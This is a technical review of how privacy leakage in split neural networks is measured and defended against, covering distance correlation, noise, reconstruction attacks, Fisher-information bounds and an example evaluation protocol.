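The only reconstruction test in the 2019 paper uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, with the leak loss applied to the middle layer. As the weight of the leak loss increased, the network became worse at rebuilding handwritten digits. But the network was trained to rebuild images and lower the leak loss at the same time, so the result shows that these goals conflict. It doesn't show what an attacker could recover from a finished classifier.

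### The decoder test in *NoPeek*

In the 2020 paper, Vepakomma and colleagues went beyond the fall in distance correlation from 0.6 to 0.22, which they apparently measured on photographs of faces, and ran an attack on finished classifiers:

1. Train two ResNet-18 classifiers on the same images, one with the leak loss and one without.
2. Run the validation images through each classifier and save the activations.
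3. Train a decoder on 90% of the pairs of activations and images.
4. Use the decoder to rebuild the remaining 10%, and compare the two classifiers.

For CIFAR-10, this gives the attacker 9,000 matched pairs, far more than most real attackers would have. The decoder also trains on activations from the defended network, so the defence can't pass just because the decoder was trained on different activations. Both choices make the test harder for the defence to pass.

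On face images, the decoder's output for the defended network looked much like the average face in the dataset, and most people were unidentifiable. The classifier still predicted attributes of the person in the photograph with an accuracy of 0.82. These results are good evidence that the defence worked against that decoder.

The other results are weaker. On CIFAR-10, the decoder produced poor images even without the defence, so there was little for the defence to hide. On photographs of the retina, fine blood vessels disappeared from the reconstructions both with and without the leak loss, although more so with it. The paper uses a single decoder design and acknowledges that better ones may exist.

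Vepakomma and colleagues also compared NoPeek with adding uniform noise to the activations. The noise stopped reconstruction but reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. They seem to have tested only noise this strong, so the comparison doesn't show how moderate noise would have performed.

One variant of the defence aims to hide a single attribute. The network learned to predict two attributes of a face, such as age and gender, while the leak loss reduced the distance correlation between the activations and race. The evidence that this hides race is a set of blurred reconstructions. A more direct test would train a classifier to predict race from the activations, because an attacker could predict race without reconstructing the face.

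### A server that steers the training

Pasquini and colleagues tested the leak loss against their hijacking attack, in which the server sends gradients that push the client's layers towards activations it can decode. The leak loss pushes the same layers towards a low distance correlation. The client adds the two gradients, so the outcome depends on their relative size, and the server controls the size of its own gradient.

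On MNIST, a weight of 100 on the distance correlation loss did not affect the attack. Raising the weight, up to 10,000, eventually stopped it, but this loss then outweighed all the others, so the network couldn't have learned the client's real task either. The server could restore the attack by multiplying its own loss by 25. This has the same effect on the balance as dividing the client's weight by 25, so a weight of 10,000 acts like a weight of 400.

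The client could limit the size of the gradients it accepts, but that would also weaken the gradients from an honest server and reduce accuracy.

A score from honest training doesn't measure what a server can learn when it steers the client's training, and computing the score during the real training run wouldn't solve this. Pasquini and colleagues trained a network on face photographs to have a low distance correlation while still allowing reconstruction. Its distance correlation was as low as that of a network trained only to lower the score, yet a decoder could still rebuild the faces. This is a learned version of the scrambled code. If a server steered the client towards such a network, the client's score would look good throughout.

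The hijacking attack shows that a low distance correlation doesn't protect against every server. This doesn't contradict the claims in *NoPeek*, which explicitly excludes malicious training. In 2025, Shabbir and colleagues still listed the attack among the main kinds of reconstruction attack.

### Comparing the leak loss with added noise

In *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (2021), Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared NoPeek with a simpler defence, in which the client adds random noise to its smashed data before sending them. They trained a small classifier on 40,000 MNIST digits and a decoder on 5,000 other digits and their activations. Both defences had little effect on the classifier's accuracy.

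| Defence during training | Accuracy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| NoPeek, weight 0.1 | 98.0% | 0.47 |
| NoPeek, weight 0.5 | 97.9% | 0.37 |
| Noise, scale 0.1 | 98.2% | 0.80 |
| Noise, scale 0.5 | 98.2% | 0.80 |
| NoPeek, weight 0.5, and noise, scale 0.5 | 97.4% | 0.44 |

NoPeek scores clearly better than noise on distance correlation, and adding noise to NoPeek worsens its score. However, the reconstructions suggest that noise hides the digits better. With NoPeek at 0.5, the decoder still produced clear digits, though they looked more generic. With noise at a scale of 0.5, it recovered only the broad structure of the digits, and at 1.0 it recovered nothing recognisable.

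The noise scores barely changed between scales of 0.1 and 0.5, while the pictures went from almost complete reconstructions to rough outlines. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks in the table were trained with noise, while those used for the pictures had noise added only after training. The table also has no entry for a scale of 1.0.

Titcombe and colleagues trained with batches of 32. In batches that small, even unrelated data with 16 independent dimensions typically score about 0.8. If they also computed the reported scores on batches of that size, much of the 0.80 could be bias, and noise tends to increase that bias.

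The two defences also hid different things. NoPeek removed individual features, such as the slant of a handwritten 1, but a reader could still tell which digit it was. Titcombe and colleagues recommend NoPeek when the class itself is sensitive, such as whether a patient has a disease, and noise when the individual's identity is sensitive. Their pictures seem to support the opposite advice for NoPeek, since the class was still recognisable.

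Their attack didn't need much data or knowledge. Without a defence, a decoder trained on 250 images recovered the class of most digits, and one trained on 1,250 also recovered many individual details. A decoder trained only on handwritten letters still rebuilt digits well enough to read.

### A stronger attack from an honest server

Xu, Yang and colleagues introduced the FORA attack in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024). As in the passive attack by Zhu, Luo and colleagues, an honest server trains a decoder and a stand-in for the client's layers on public images. Unlike that attack, FORA doesn't need the server's own part of the network.

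Because FORA sends no forged gradients, clients can't detect it the way they can detect hijacking. Xu and colleagues tested a detector that compares the gradients for images with the same label and with different labels. It caught the hijacking attack because the hijacking server's gradients don't differ by label as an honest server's do. A server that runs FORA sends genuine gradients, so it would pass.

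They then tested FORA against a leakage loss based on distance correlation. The weight on this loss runs from 0 to 1, and the classification loss gets the remainder. The last row shows the strongest noise they added to the smashed data. A higher LPIPS means a worse reconstruction.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: SSIM | CIFAR-10: LPIPS | Faces: accuracy | Faces: SSIM | Faces: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
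| None | 71.3% | 0.83 | 0.25 | 91.9% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Distance correlation, 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.69 | 0.36 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Distance correlation, 0.5 | 70.1% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 92.2% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Distance correlation, 0.8 | 69.7% | 0.56 | 0.47 | 91.9% | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Strongest noise | 70.6% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 92.4% | 0.14 | 0.70 |

The leak loss improved privacy and reduced accuracy only slightly. But even at a weight of 0.8, the CIFAR-10 reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.56, and *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports that the defence mainly removed colour and left the structure of the images. The strongest noise protected both image sets better than the leak loss, with no greater loss of accuracy, which agrees with what Titcombe and colleagues saw on digits.

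By the 0.3 rule, the strongest leak loss would count as private for faces but not for CIFAR-10. The face result probably depends on the attacker's public images. FORA learned from one collection of faces and attacked another. When Xu and colleagues gave it faces from the collection it was attacking, the SSIM without a defence rose from 0.48 to 0.78. They didn't repeat the defence test with those images, so an attacker who had them might reach an SSIM above 0.27 despite the defence.

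The choice of attack affected the score even more than the defence did. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network with the same cut, an earlier attack called UnSplit reached an SSIM of 0.10, and another called PCAT reached 0.64. The undefended network therefore looks safer under UnSplit than the defended network does under FORA.

The paper doesn't report the distance correlations that training reached, so we can't tell from its results how much protection a given score provides. Jin and colleagues' tests on language models have the same gap.

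### Binarised split learning under attack

Pham and colleagues tested their binarised client layers against the hijacking attack on MNIST. They measured how many reconstructions a digit classifier could identify.

| Client's layers | Network | Accuracy during the attack | Reconstructions identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ordinary | 97% | 71% |
| One | Binarised | 94% | 10% |
| Two | Ordinary | 98% | 96% |
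| Two | Binarised | 95% | 64% |

With one client layer, the reconstructions had a mean squared error of 0.7 for both networks, so binarising would have looked useless by pixel error alone.

An error of 0.7 is also surprisingly large for images that a classifier can read. Pasquini and colleagues scaled pixels from −1 to 1. On that scale, a black picture has an average error of about 0.45 against MNIST digits, because most of each image is black. If Pham and colleagues used the same scale, the ordinary network's reconstructions were further from the originals than a black picture is, yet the classifier identified 71% of them. A change in brightness or stroke thickness can add a lot of pixel error without making a digit unreadable.

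The scores from honest training would not have predicted the effect of a second layer under attack either. On CIFAR-10, adding a second binarised layer to the client raised KL divergence and lowered SSIM, which both indicate less leakage. Under attack on MNIST, the second layer raised the share of readable reconstructions from 10% to 64%. The image sets differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that scores from honest training are a poor guide to leakage when the server steers training.

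The attack probably depends on the range of functions that the server can steer the client's layers to compute. A single layer with weights of +1 and −1 can compute only a limited set of functions, and a second layer enlarges that set. Pham and colleagues also observe that the attack is much less effective when the client has few layers.

If this explanation is right, the protection comes from the layer being hard to steer, and the smashed data may still contain most of the image. A decoder trained by an honest server would test that, but the paper reports no such attack. An honest server doesn't need to steer the layer, so the 10% may not apply to it.

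The attack may also have been milder than the original. Pham and colleagues describe a server that mixes honest gradients with malicious ones, which would explain why accuracy stayed above 90%. A server that ignored the client's task completely, as Pasquini and colleagues' did, might steer the layer further.

Pham and colleagues also claim that binarising provides differential privacy by itself, because a small amount of noise would leave the signs unchanged. But differential privacy requires actual randomness. Without it, each image always produces the same signs, so the server can tell apart any two images with different signs with certainty. Differential privacy doesn't allow this for any finite ε, unless the failure probability δ is 1.

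They also test a version that replaces some of the signs at random, which gives a real guarantee, but only for each sign separately. An image produces thousands of signs, so the guarantee for the whole image is far weaker than the ε for one sign suggests.

### Blank filters

When Pham and colleagues trained the binarised layer with SSIM as the leak loss, some filters became zero. A blank channel shares no pattern with the image, so its SSIM is close to 0 wherever the image has detail. The leakage score is averaged over channels, so a few blank ones lower it.

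Suppose all 64 channels have an SSIM of 0.2, and training blanks half of them and leaves the rest unchanged. The average falls from 0.2 to 0.1, a drop as large as the improvement that Pham and colleagues report on MNIST. But the server still receives 32 channels that are as revealing as before, and each may contain the outline of the digit.

The paper suggests that the client could delete the blank filters to save computation. In this example, deleting them would raise the average SSIM back to 0.2, although the server would receive the same information. The paper doesn't give the number of filters that went blank, so it's unclear how much of the reported improvement came from them.

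### How researchers judge defences in 2026

Two defences from 2026 rely entirely on scores taken after an attack, and neither reports distance correlation or KL divergence.

In LightSplit, the client multiplies its activations by a fixed random matrix and sends, for example, one number for every eight activations. The server knows the matrix but receives too few numbers to recover all the activations. An optional penalty pulls the numbers for images of the same class closer together, so that each image's numbers are more typical of its class.

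Cihangiroglu and colleagues tested this against FORA, UnSplit and SDAR, the passive attack by Zhu, Luo and colleagues. In the FORA and SDAR tests, the attacker first used the known matrix to turn the numbers back into approximate activations. The results for SDAR on CIFAR-10 are:

| What the client sends | Mean squared error | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.008 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
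| Activations after learned compression | 0.019 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| LightSplit without the class penalty | 0.016 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| LightSplit, penalty weight 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| LightSplit, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Every version of LightSplit made the attack less effective by all three scores. But the ranking of the settings depends on the score. By mean squared error, learned compression protects slightly better than LightSplit without the penalty, but by SSIM and LPIPS it protects much worse. Raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improves LPIPS but makes the other two scores worse. The table has one value per setting and no range across runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

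Distance correlation would probably have missed most of LightSplit's effect. Random matrices of this kind approximately preserve the relative distances between points, which is why the server can still classify the images. Distance correlation depends only on these distances, so without the class penalty it should hardly change, even though SDAR's SSIM fell from 0.83 to 0.52.

The UnSplit attack produced only black images from LightSplit. Its error over the digits' strokes was 27% higher than without a defence and was identical for every compression level and penalty weight tested, so the scores of this failed attack can't show whether stronger compression protects better. As with binarised split learning, the error also rose little for such a large change in the images, which went from identifiable digits to solid black.

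The privacy and accuracy results also come from different experiments. Cihangiroglu and colleagues ran each attack with its original network and settings, but measured accuracy in a separate setup. The paper's claim of keeping over 95% of the original accuracy therefore doesn't apply to the networks they attacked. The class penalty can also reduce accuracy substantially. A weight of 0.1 reduced LightSplit's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly half when each client kept its own first layers instead of sharing them.

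They exclude steering servers and leave those to separate detection methods. They give no formal guarantee, and say that a server could still learn what a typical image of each class looks like.

**KD-UFSL.** Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan (2026), in *Guarding the Middle*, combine two older ideas. Each client adds random noise to its images before running its layers, and a server then averages the smashed data from groups of at least three clients. The letters "KD" stand for k-anonymous and differentially private. The attacker trains one inversion network on similar images to turn smashed data back into pictures. With a ResNet-18 split between client and server, the results were:

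| Image set | SSIM without → with the defence | Mean squared error without → with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.95 → 0.55 | 0.007 → 0.086 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.85 → 0.57 | 0.046 → 0.099 |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 0.16 → 0.11 | 0.34 → 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.21 → 0.12 | 0.66 → 0.43 |

Both scores improved on the colour images. On letters and clothing, SSIM improved but the mean squared error fell, so the reconstructions were closer to the originals pixel by pixel. This can happen when a decoder can't determine the details and produces a blurred average. A blur shares little structure with the original, but it often has a smaller squared error than a sharp picture with misplaced details.

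The attack performed badly with two other networks even without the defence. For example, the SSIM on CIFAR-10 was 0.07 with a ResNet-50, so the defence could hardly improve the score. With a small four-layer network on SVHN, both scores were worse with the defence than without it, although Zaland and colleagues write that both improved.

The position of the cut had a larger effect than the defence. Moving it one block deeper in the ResNet-18 lowered the SSIM on CIFAR-10 from 0.55 to 0.04. This may mean that the deeper activations are much safer, or that the inversion network was too weak to invert them.

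The test also leaves out the separate server that, according to the paper's description, does the averaging. Each client's own smashed data therefore still leave the device, and the reconstruction scores don't measure what that server could learn from those data before averaging them.

The evidence that designers offer for their own defences has changed as follows:

| Defence | Scores reported | Reconstruction tests by its designers |
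|---|---|---|
| NoPeek, 2019 | Distance correlation | An autoencoder |
| NoPeek, 2020 | Distance correlation, pixel error | A decoder trained on matched pairs |
| Binarised split learning, 2022 | KL divergence, SSIM, distance correlation, pixel error, share identified by a classifier | Hijacking |
| LightSplit, 2026 | Mean squared error, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | SDAR, FORA, UnSplit |
| KD-UFSL, 2026 | Mean squared error, SSIM | One inversion network |

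The 2026 papers measure what an attacker rebuilds, which is closer to the harm that clients care about than the similarity between activations and images. But both evaluate the rebuilt images with similarity scores and example pictures. Neither reports how often a person or a classifier could identify the reconstructions, the measure that revealed the effect of binarising.

### What the scores are still good for

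Researchers who use these scores can reasonably reply that distance correlation needs no tuning or second network, and that training can use its gradient directly. By contrast, one estimator of mutual information that Vepakomma and colleagues cite needs three nested loops of optimisation.

Attacks take even more computation. To run FORA, an evaluator has to train a stand-in client, a discriminator and a decoder for every setting of the defence. A client comparing twenty values of α₁ can compute twenty distance correlations in far less time, then run the attacks only on the few best candidates.

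Vepakomma and colleagues also present their decoder test as a fair comparison between training with and without the leak loss, not as the best possible attack. A mediocre attack can still be useful for this comparison if it is the same for both networks and succeeds against the undefended one.

The FORA results partly support this view. On both image sets, each increase in the weight on distance correlation lowered the SSIM of the reconstructions, so by this measure the leak loss could be used to adjust reconstruction quality for one defence on one network against one attacker. LPIPS also indicated worse reconstructions at every step on CIFAR-10, but on faces it indicated slightly better reconstructions at a weight of 0.5 than at 0.2.

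The reply doesn't extend to comparisons between different kinds of defence. On MNIST, NoPeek scored far better than noise on distance correlation, but noise looked more protective in the pictures. Testing against a fixed attacker can also overstate the strength of a defence trained against that attacker, as happened with Noorbakhsh and colleagues' defence for language models.

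## What other evidence should a leakage claim rest on?

Neither an attack test nor the three statistics limit what a better attacker could recover. A leakage claim is stronger if it also rests on a proven lower bound on the reconstruction error, or on controls showing that the attack test would have detected a leak. Most such bounds are useful only when the client adds noise to its smashed data, so a claim about an ordinary split network depends mainly on well-controlled attacks.

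### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much the distribution of the smashed data changes when the input changes slightly. If a slightly brighter pixel shifts the smashed data by much more than the noise does, the server can estimate that pixel precisely.

*Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* turned this into a single number for split networks, diagonal Fisher information leakage (dFIL). The client adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every activation. J is a table that lists how much each activation changes per unit change in each input number. For an input of d numbers,

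dFIL = (sum of the squared entries of J) / (d σ²)

An unbiased attacker, whose guesses average out to the true input, then has a mean squared error of at least 1/dFIL. For example, if the client sends 5 times a pixel's value plus noise with standard deviation 0.5, dFIL is 25/0.25 = 100 and the error is at least 0.01. An attacker who divides the received value by 5 reaches that error. The client can't lower dFIL by shrinking the activations and the noise by the same factor. Without noise, dFIL is infinite and the lower bound on the error is zero.

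The floor applies only to unbiased attackers, which excludes most real ones. A floor of 1, which the paper treats as nearly perfect privacy for pixels between 0 and 1, can still let an attacker see the outline of a large shape. Suppose every pixel is either 0 or 1 and the client sends each one with noise of standard deviation 1, which gives a floor of 1. An attacker who knows that pixels are black or white guesses each one correctly 69% of the time. If the image consists of uniform blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, averaging the 16 noisy values in a block raises this to 98%, enough to see the outline. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, make a simpler objection to an earlier bound of this type. Someone who always guesses mid-grey has an error of at most 0.25, far below the supposed floor of 1.

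In the paper's own tests, the error of an unbiased attack on MNIST never fell below the floor, even when the client sent 10,000 activations for 784 pixels. The paper also tested an attack on CIFAR-10 that was biased towards smooth images. The SSIM of its reconstructions fell as dFIL fell, and at 1/dFIL = 10 nothing in them was recognisable at any of three cuts in a ResNet-18. At the earlier cuts, this much noise greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, which was 93.1% without noise.

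| Cut | Accuracy at 1/dFIL = 10 | With a compression layer and training to need less noise |
|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| After block 4 | 17.8% | 86.9% |
| After block 6 | 91.3% | 90.2% |

At the last cut the attack failed whatever the value of dFIL, so there dFIL suggested more risk than the attack could confirm.

### Attackers with prior knowledge

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, extended the floor to any attacker, biased or not:

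mean squared error ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + prior information)

The prior information measures how much someone can guess about an input before seeing the smashed data. The tests used simulated inputs drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 0.0025, which gives a prior information of 400. At a dFIL of 1, the unbiased floor would be 1, while the new floor is 1/401, or about 0.0025, which is the error of an attacker who ignores the smashed data and guesses the average. In these tests, an attack that used the prior had an error below the unbiased floor but not below the new one.

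For photographs, the evaluator has to estimate the prior from samples. Maeng and colleagues warn that the estimate can be too low, which would make the floor too high, and they recommend treating it as a guideline. Bourne and Allison point out that an attack in the 2023 paper went below the estimated floor in some settings.

### From Fisher information to entropy

FSInfo, the 2025 measure by Deng and colleagues, uses Fisher information to approximate their definition of leakage, −H(X̂|X). They assume that the strongest attacker's guesses form a bell curve around the true input, with the smallest spread that Fisher information allows for an unbiased attacker. To save time, they keep only the Fisher information of each input number on its own. In that form, the measure is

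FSInfo = ½ × (average of the logarithm of each input number's Fisher information) − 1.42

A higher FSInfo means more leakage. Because FSInfo takes logarithms before averaging, it would be minus infinity if the client's layers completely ignored one corner pixel, since that pixel's Fisher information would be 0. The server could still see every other pixel. The resulting infinite lower bound on the attacker's error is formally correct, because no unbiased attacker can exist in that case, but it is useless in practice.

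Deng and colleagues also derive a "worst-case" bound. Suppose the input is one of 1,024 equally likely images, so identifying it takes 10 bits, and the attacker's guess carries 3 bits of information about it. The bound's key factor is 1 − (3 + 1)/10 = 0.6, which means the attacker picks the wrong image at least 60% of the time. The "worst case" is the image that is hardest for the best attacker to rebuild. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for the most exposed patient, whose scan may be easy to rebuild.

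One study compared FSInfo with dFIL, distance correlation and an estimate of mutual information at four cuts in each of two networks, using CIFAR-10 and a trained decoder. FSInfo tracked changes in the decoder's error best, with a correlation of 0.99 on both networks. However, each correlation rests on only four points, all from networks without a defence. In a separate test, training with the NoPeek penalty lowered FSInfo, but without attack results it is unclear whether the score remains accurate once a client trains against leakage. The evaluator must also assume some noise to compute FSInfo. If the real client sends exact activations, the bound describes a noisier system than the real one.

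*Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (2025) derives a lower bound of the same form from H(X|Z), the uncertainty that remains about the input after seeing the smashed data. H(X|Z) doesn't depend on how an attacker guesses, so the bound also covers attackers with prior knowledge and full access to the client's layers. However, H(X|Z) is hard to compute, and the paper uses an approximation for training.

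### Where the floors are loose

Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, showed that the 2023 floor can be far too low because it averages the Fisher information before inverting it. Suppose a client sends two pixels, with noise of 0.01 on one and 0.1 on the other. Their Fisher information is 10,000 and 100. An attacker with no prior knowledge who takes the noisy values at face value has a mean squared error of 0.00505. The floors are:

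| Method | Floor |
|---|---|
| dFIL: invert the average information | 0.0002 |
| FSInfo: invert the geometric mean | 0.001 |
| Hwang and colleagues: invert each, then average | 0.00505 |

All three are valid, but only the last matches what the attacker can achieve. Hwang and colleagues also derive a floor for clients that add no noise, provided the layers ignore the same combinations of pixels in every image. For example, a client that sends only the average of each 2 by 2 block qualifies, because the server can only guess the differences within a block. Early convolutional layers often output more numbers than the image contains and may ignore nothing, in which case this floor is zero too.

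In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, no attack broke the bounds for either pixel error or LPIPS. The bounds also improved on the 2023 bound.

### Bounding what matters in the picture

Bourne and Allison let the evaluator choose what to measure, such as pixels, LPIPS features or one region of the image. Their bound combines the entropy h of the chosen features with γ, the number of bits that the attacker's observations reveal. For m features, leaving out a small correction,

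total squared error ≥ (m / 2πe) × 2^(2(h − γ)/m)

They divide the typical error by the error of the best guess without any observations, which is the average image. A ratio of 1 means the attacker gained nothing.

They apply this to a different leak from the one in split learning. Their attacker tries to rebuild a training image by watching a model's weights during training with DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. On CelebA faces at ε = 16, usually considered weak protection, the ratio was at least 0.51 in pixels and 0.59 in LPIPS, and the model's accuracy was 96.1%. The average error of their attacks stayed above the bound, but the error on some individual images fell below it, because the bound covers only the average over the population. Most of the looseness they could trace came from splitting the features into blocks and counting the whole leak in every block,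 which lowered the guaranteed ratio by 0.10 to 0.33.

To use the framework in split learning, a client would need an upper limit on γ, which it could get by capping the size of its activations and adding noise. With 4,096 activations, an average squared value of at most 1 and noise of variance 1, the smashed data carry at most 2,048 bits. For a 32 by 32 colour image with independent, normally distributed values, the ratio could not fall below 0.63. Real images are more predictable, so their lower limit would be smaller.

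### Controls for an attack test

When no useful floor exists, a failed attack is the main evidence of safety, so the evaluator has to show that the attack could have succeeded. Politis and Pappas examined a split language model that had passed its privacy check. The client hid 32 real rows of activations among 48 decoys and sent all 80 to the server, which trained the middle layers. The client kept the final layers and the loss, so it also sent gradients back to the server, but the privacy check had tested only the activations.

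The client's loss ignored the decoy rows, so their gradients were exactly zero. The server could identify the real rows by their nonzero gradients, without training any attack. This worked on all 4,096 recorded batches in each of nine training runs.

Politis and Pappas used several controls that apply to any split network.

A leakage claim should list every channel through which information could leak and state which ones were tested. One study listed nine, including activations, gradients, the two combined, timing, and observations accumulated over many steps. It measured three and reported that the other six were untested.

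One study planted a leak by adding a known signal that reveals tokens, at increasing coverage, and checked when each score changed. The system passed if the gain in token accuracy, including a margin for chance, stayed within 1 percentage point. It first failed at 6% coverage, so a pass could not rule out smaller leaks. A score based on the attacker's prediction loss hardly changed even at 30% coverage.

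An attack's failure on defended activations is evidence of protection only if the same attack succeeds on undefended ones. One attack identified 28.5% of tokens correctly from undefended activations, against 4.4% for a constant guess, but barely beat that guess on defended ones. On activations from another setup, the same attack did little better than guessing even without a defence, so failing against a defence there would not have shown that the defence worked.

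A leakage claim should compare accuracy with that of a simple guess. Always guessing the most common token is right 5% to 6% of the time, so the reported results are gains over that baseline.

A leakage claim should also rest on a control with shuffled labels, because an attack trained on mismatched pairs should do no better than guessing. In one case, an apparent leak about which texts were in the training data persisted after shuffling. This showed that the test itself had produced the leak, and the finding was withdrawn.

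Attacks that used the gradients correctly identified 0.65 to 1.50 more tokens per hundred than the constant guess. Most of that information was already in the activations, and the gradients mainly revealed which rows to read. In a second set of runs with better model quality, all six defended systems passed the check on activations but failed once the attacker also had the gradients. Clipping the gradients and adding noise closed this leak with almost no loss of quality. The study covers one system and a small model, so it can't show how common such gaps are. A near-zero estimate of mutual information also doesn't rule out leakage, since the MINE estimate was practically zero for a system in which an attack still beat guessing by 0.76 points.

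### Measuring the harm and the gain

*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of a model's output, such as maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction. It recommends reporting reconstruction quality together with a test of actual harm. For images, this means checking whether someone can re-identify the person or infer a sensitive attribute, since a poor reconstruction of a face may still show who it is.

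They also recommend comparing each attack with the same attack without the leaked signal. In one study they reviewed, a new membership attack that used explanations did much better than older attacks, but a version without explanations also improved on them a lot, so the explanations accounted for only part of the gain. In split learning, the equivalent baseline is an attacker with the same public images and computing power but no smashed data. If 95% of patients are healthy, for example, an attack that predicts health with 95% accuracy is no more accurate than always answering "healthy".

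### A protocol for one split image classifier

Suppose a company trains a ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs of faces. The first blocks run on the customer's device, and the customer sends labels to the server. The company wants to claim that an honest-but-curious server can't identify people or infer their sex. It is considering either a leak loss based on distance correlation or added noise.

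1. **Write down the claim and the pass marks.** The company decides in advance that the server may re-identify at most 3% of people and may gain at most 5 percentage points on sex. It lists what the server sees, which is the labels, the smashed data from every epoch and the smashed data sent after training. Repetition matters because a server that can match copies of the same photograph may average out fresh noise. Over 100 epochs this could reduce the noise up to tenfold, although the client's changing weights make it harder.

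2. **Separate the people.** The company sets aside 400 people for the test, with several photographs each, and uses different people to train the classifier and the attacks. If the same faces appeared in both groups, an attack could succeed by memorising them.

3. **Screen the settings.** It trains the classifier without a defence, with several strengths of leak loss and with several levels of noise, each from a few random starts. It computes the bias-corrected distance correlation on thousands of photographs, along with a shuffled baseline, and keeps the most promising setting of each defence. It compares defences only at similar accuracy on the age task.

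4. **Compute a floor where possible.** For the noisy client, the company computes the bound by Hwang and colleagues and compares it with the error of guessing the average face. If an attack later beats the floor, the estimate of the prior was wrong and the company discards the floor.

5. **Run several attacks on each network.** *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes two main families: searching for an image whose smashed data match the target, often with a pretrained image model to keep the result realistic, and training a decoder on public images. The company runs both, adds an attack that doesn't need the client's weights, such as FORA, and trains a classifier to predict sex directly from the smashed data. It retrains every attack on each defended network and counts the best result.

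6. **Check the test itself.** The attacks must succeed on the undefended network and gain nothing from shuffled pairs. The company then hides a small copy of the photograph in the smashed data of 5% of people, both in the attacker's training set and in the test, and confirms that the result exceeds the 3% pass mark.

7. **Score the harm.** A face-recognition network compares each reconstruction with other photographs of the 400 people and picks the best match. Pure guessing is right for one person in 400. The company also reports SSIM, LPIPS and the error relative to the average face, for each person as well as on average.

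The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Guess without smashed data | No defence | Leak loss | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the age task | – | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| Corrected distance correlation | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| SSIM of reconstructions | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Error relative to the average face | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| People re-identified | 0.25% | 71% | 22% | 1% |
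| Accuracy on sex | 58% | 97% | 94% | 66% |

The leak loss fails on both parts of the claim, although it has by far the best distance correlation and its SSIM is close to that of a guess. One successful attack is enough to refute the claim. The noise passes on identity, because the server re-identified only 4 of 400 people, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, still under the limit. It fails on sex, because the attacker gained 8 points. The company could claim that the noise protects identity against the attacks the company tried, but not that it hides sex.

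The same low numbers would be inconclusive if the attacks had also failed on the undefended network or had missed the planted copies. To extend the claim to a server that steers the training, the company would have to repeat steps 5 to 7 with the hijacking attack.

The three statistics only support the other evidence in this protocol, and a good value on any of them doesn't count as a pass. Step 3 uses distance correlation to screen the settings, and a sudden rise between versions of the model is a good reason to repeat the attacks. Step 7 uses SSIM to describe the reconstructions, and the score can count against a defence. Histogram KL divergence between photographs and reconstructions can help explain a large pixel error, for example when a decoder makes every face too dark.
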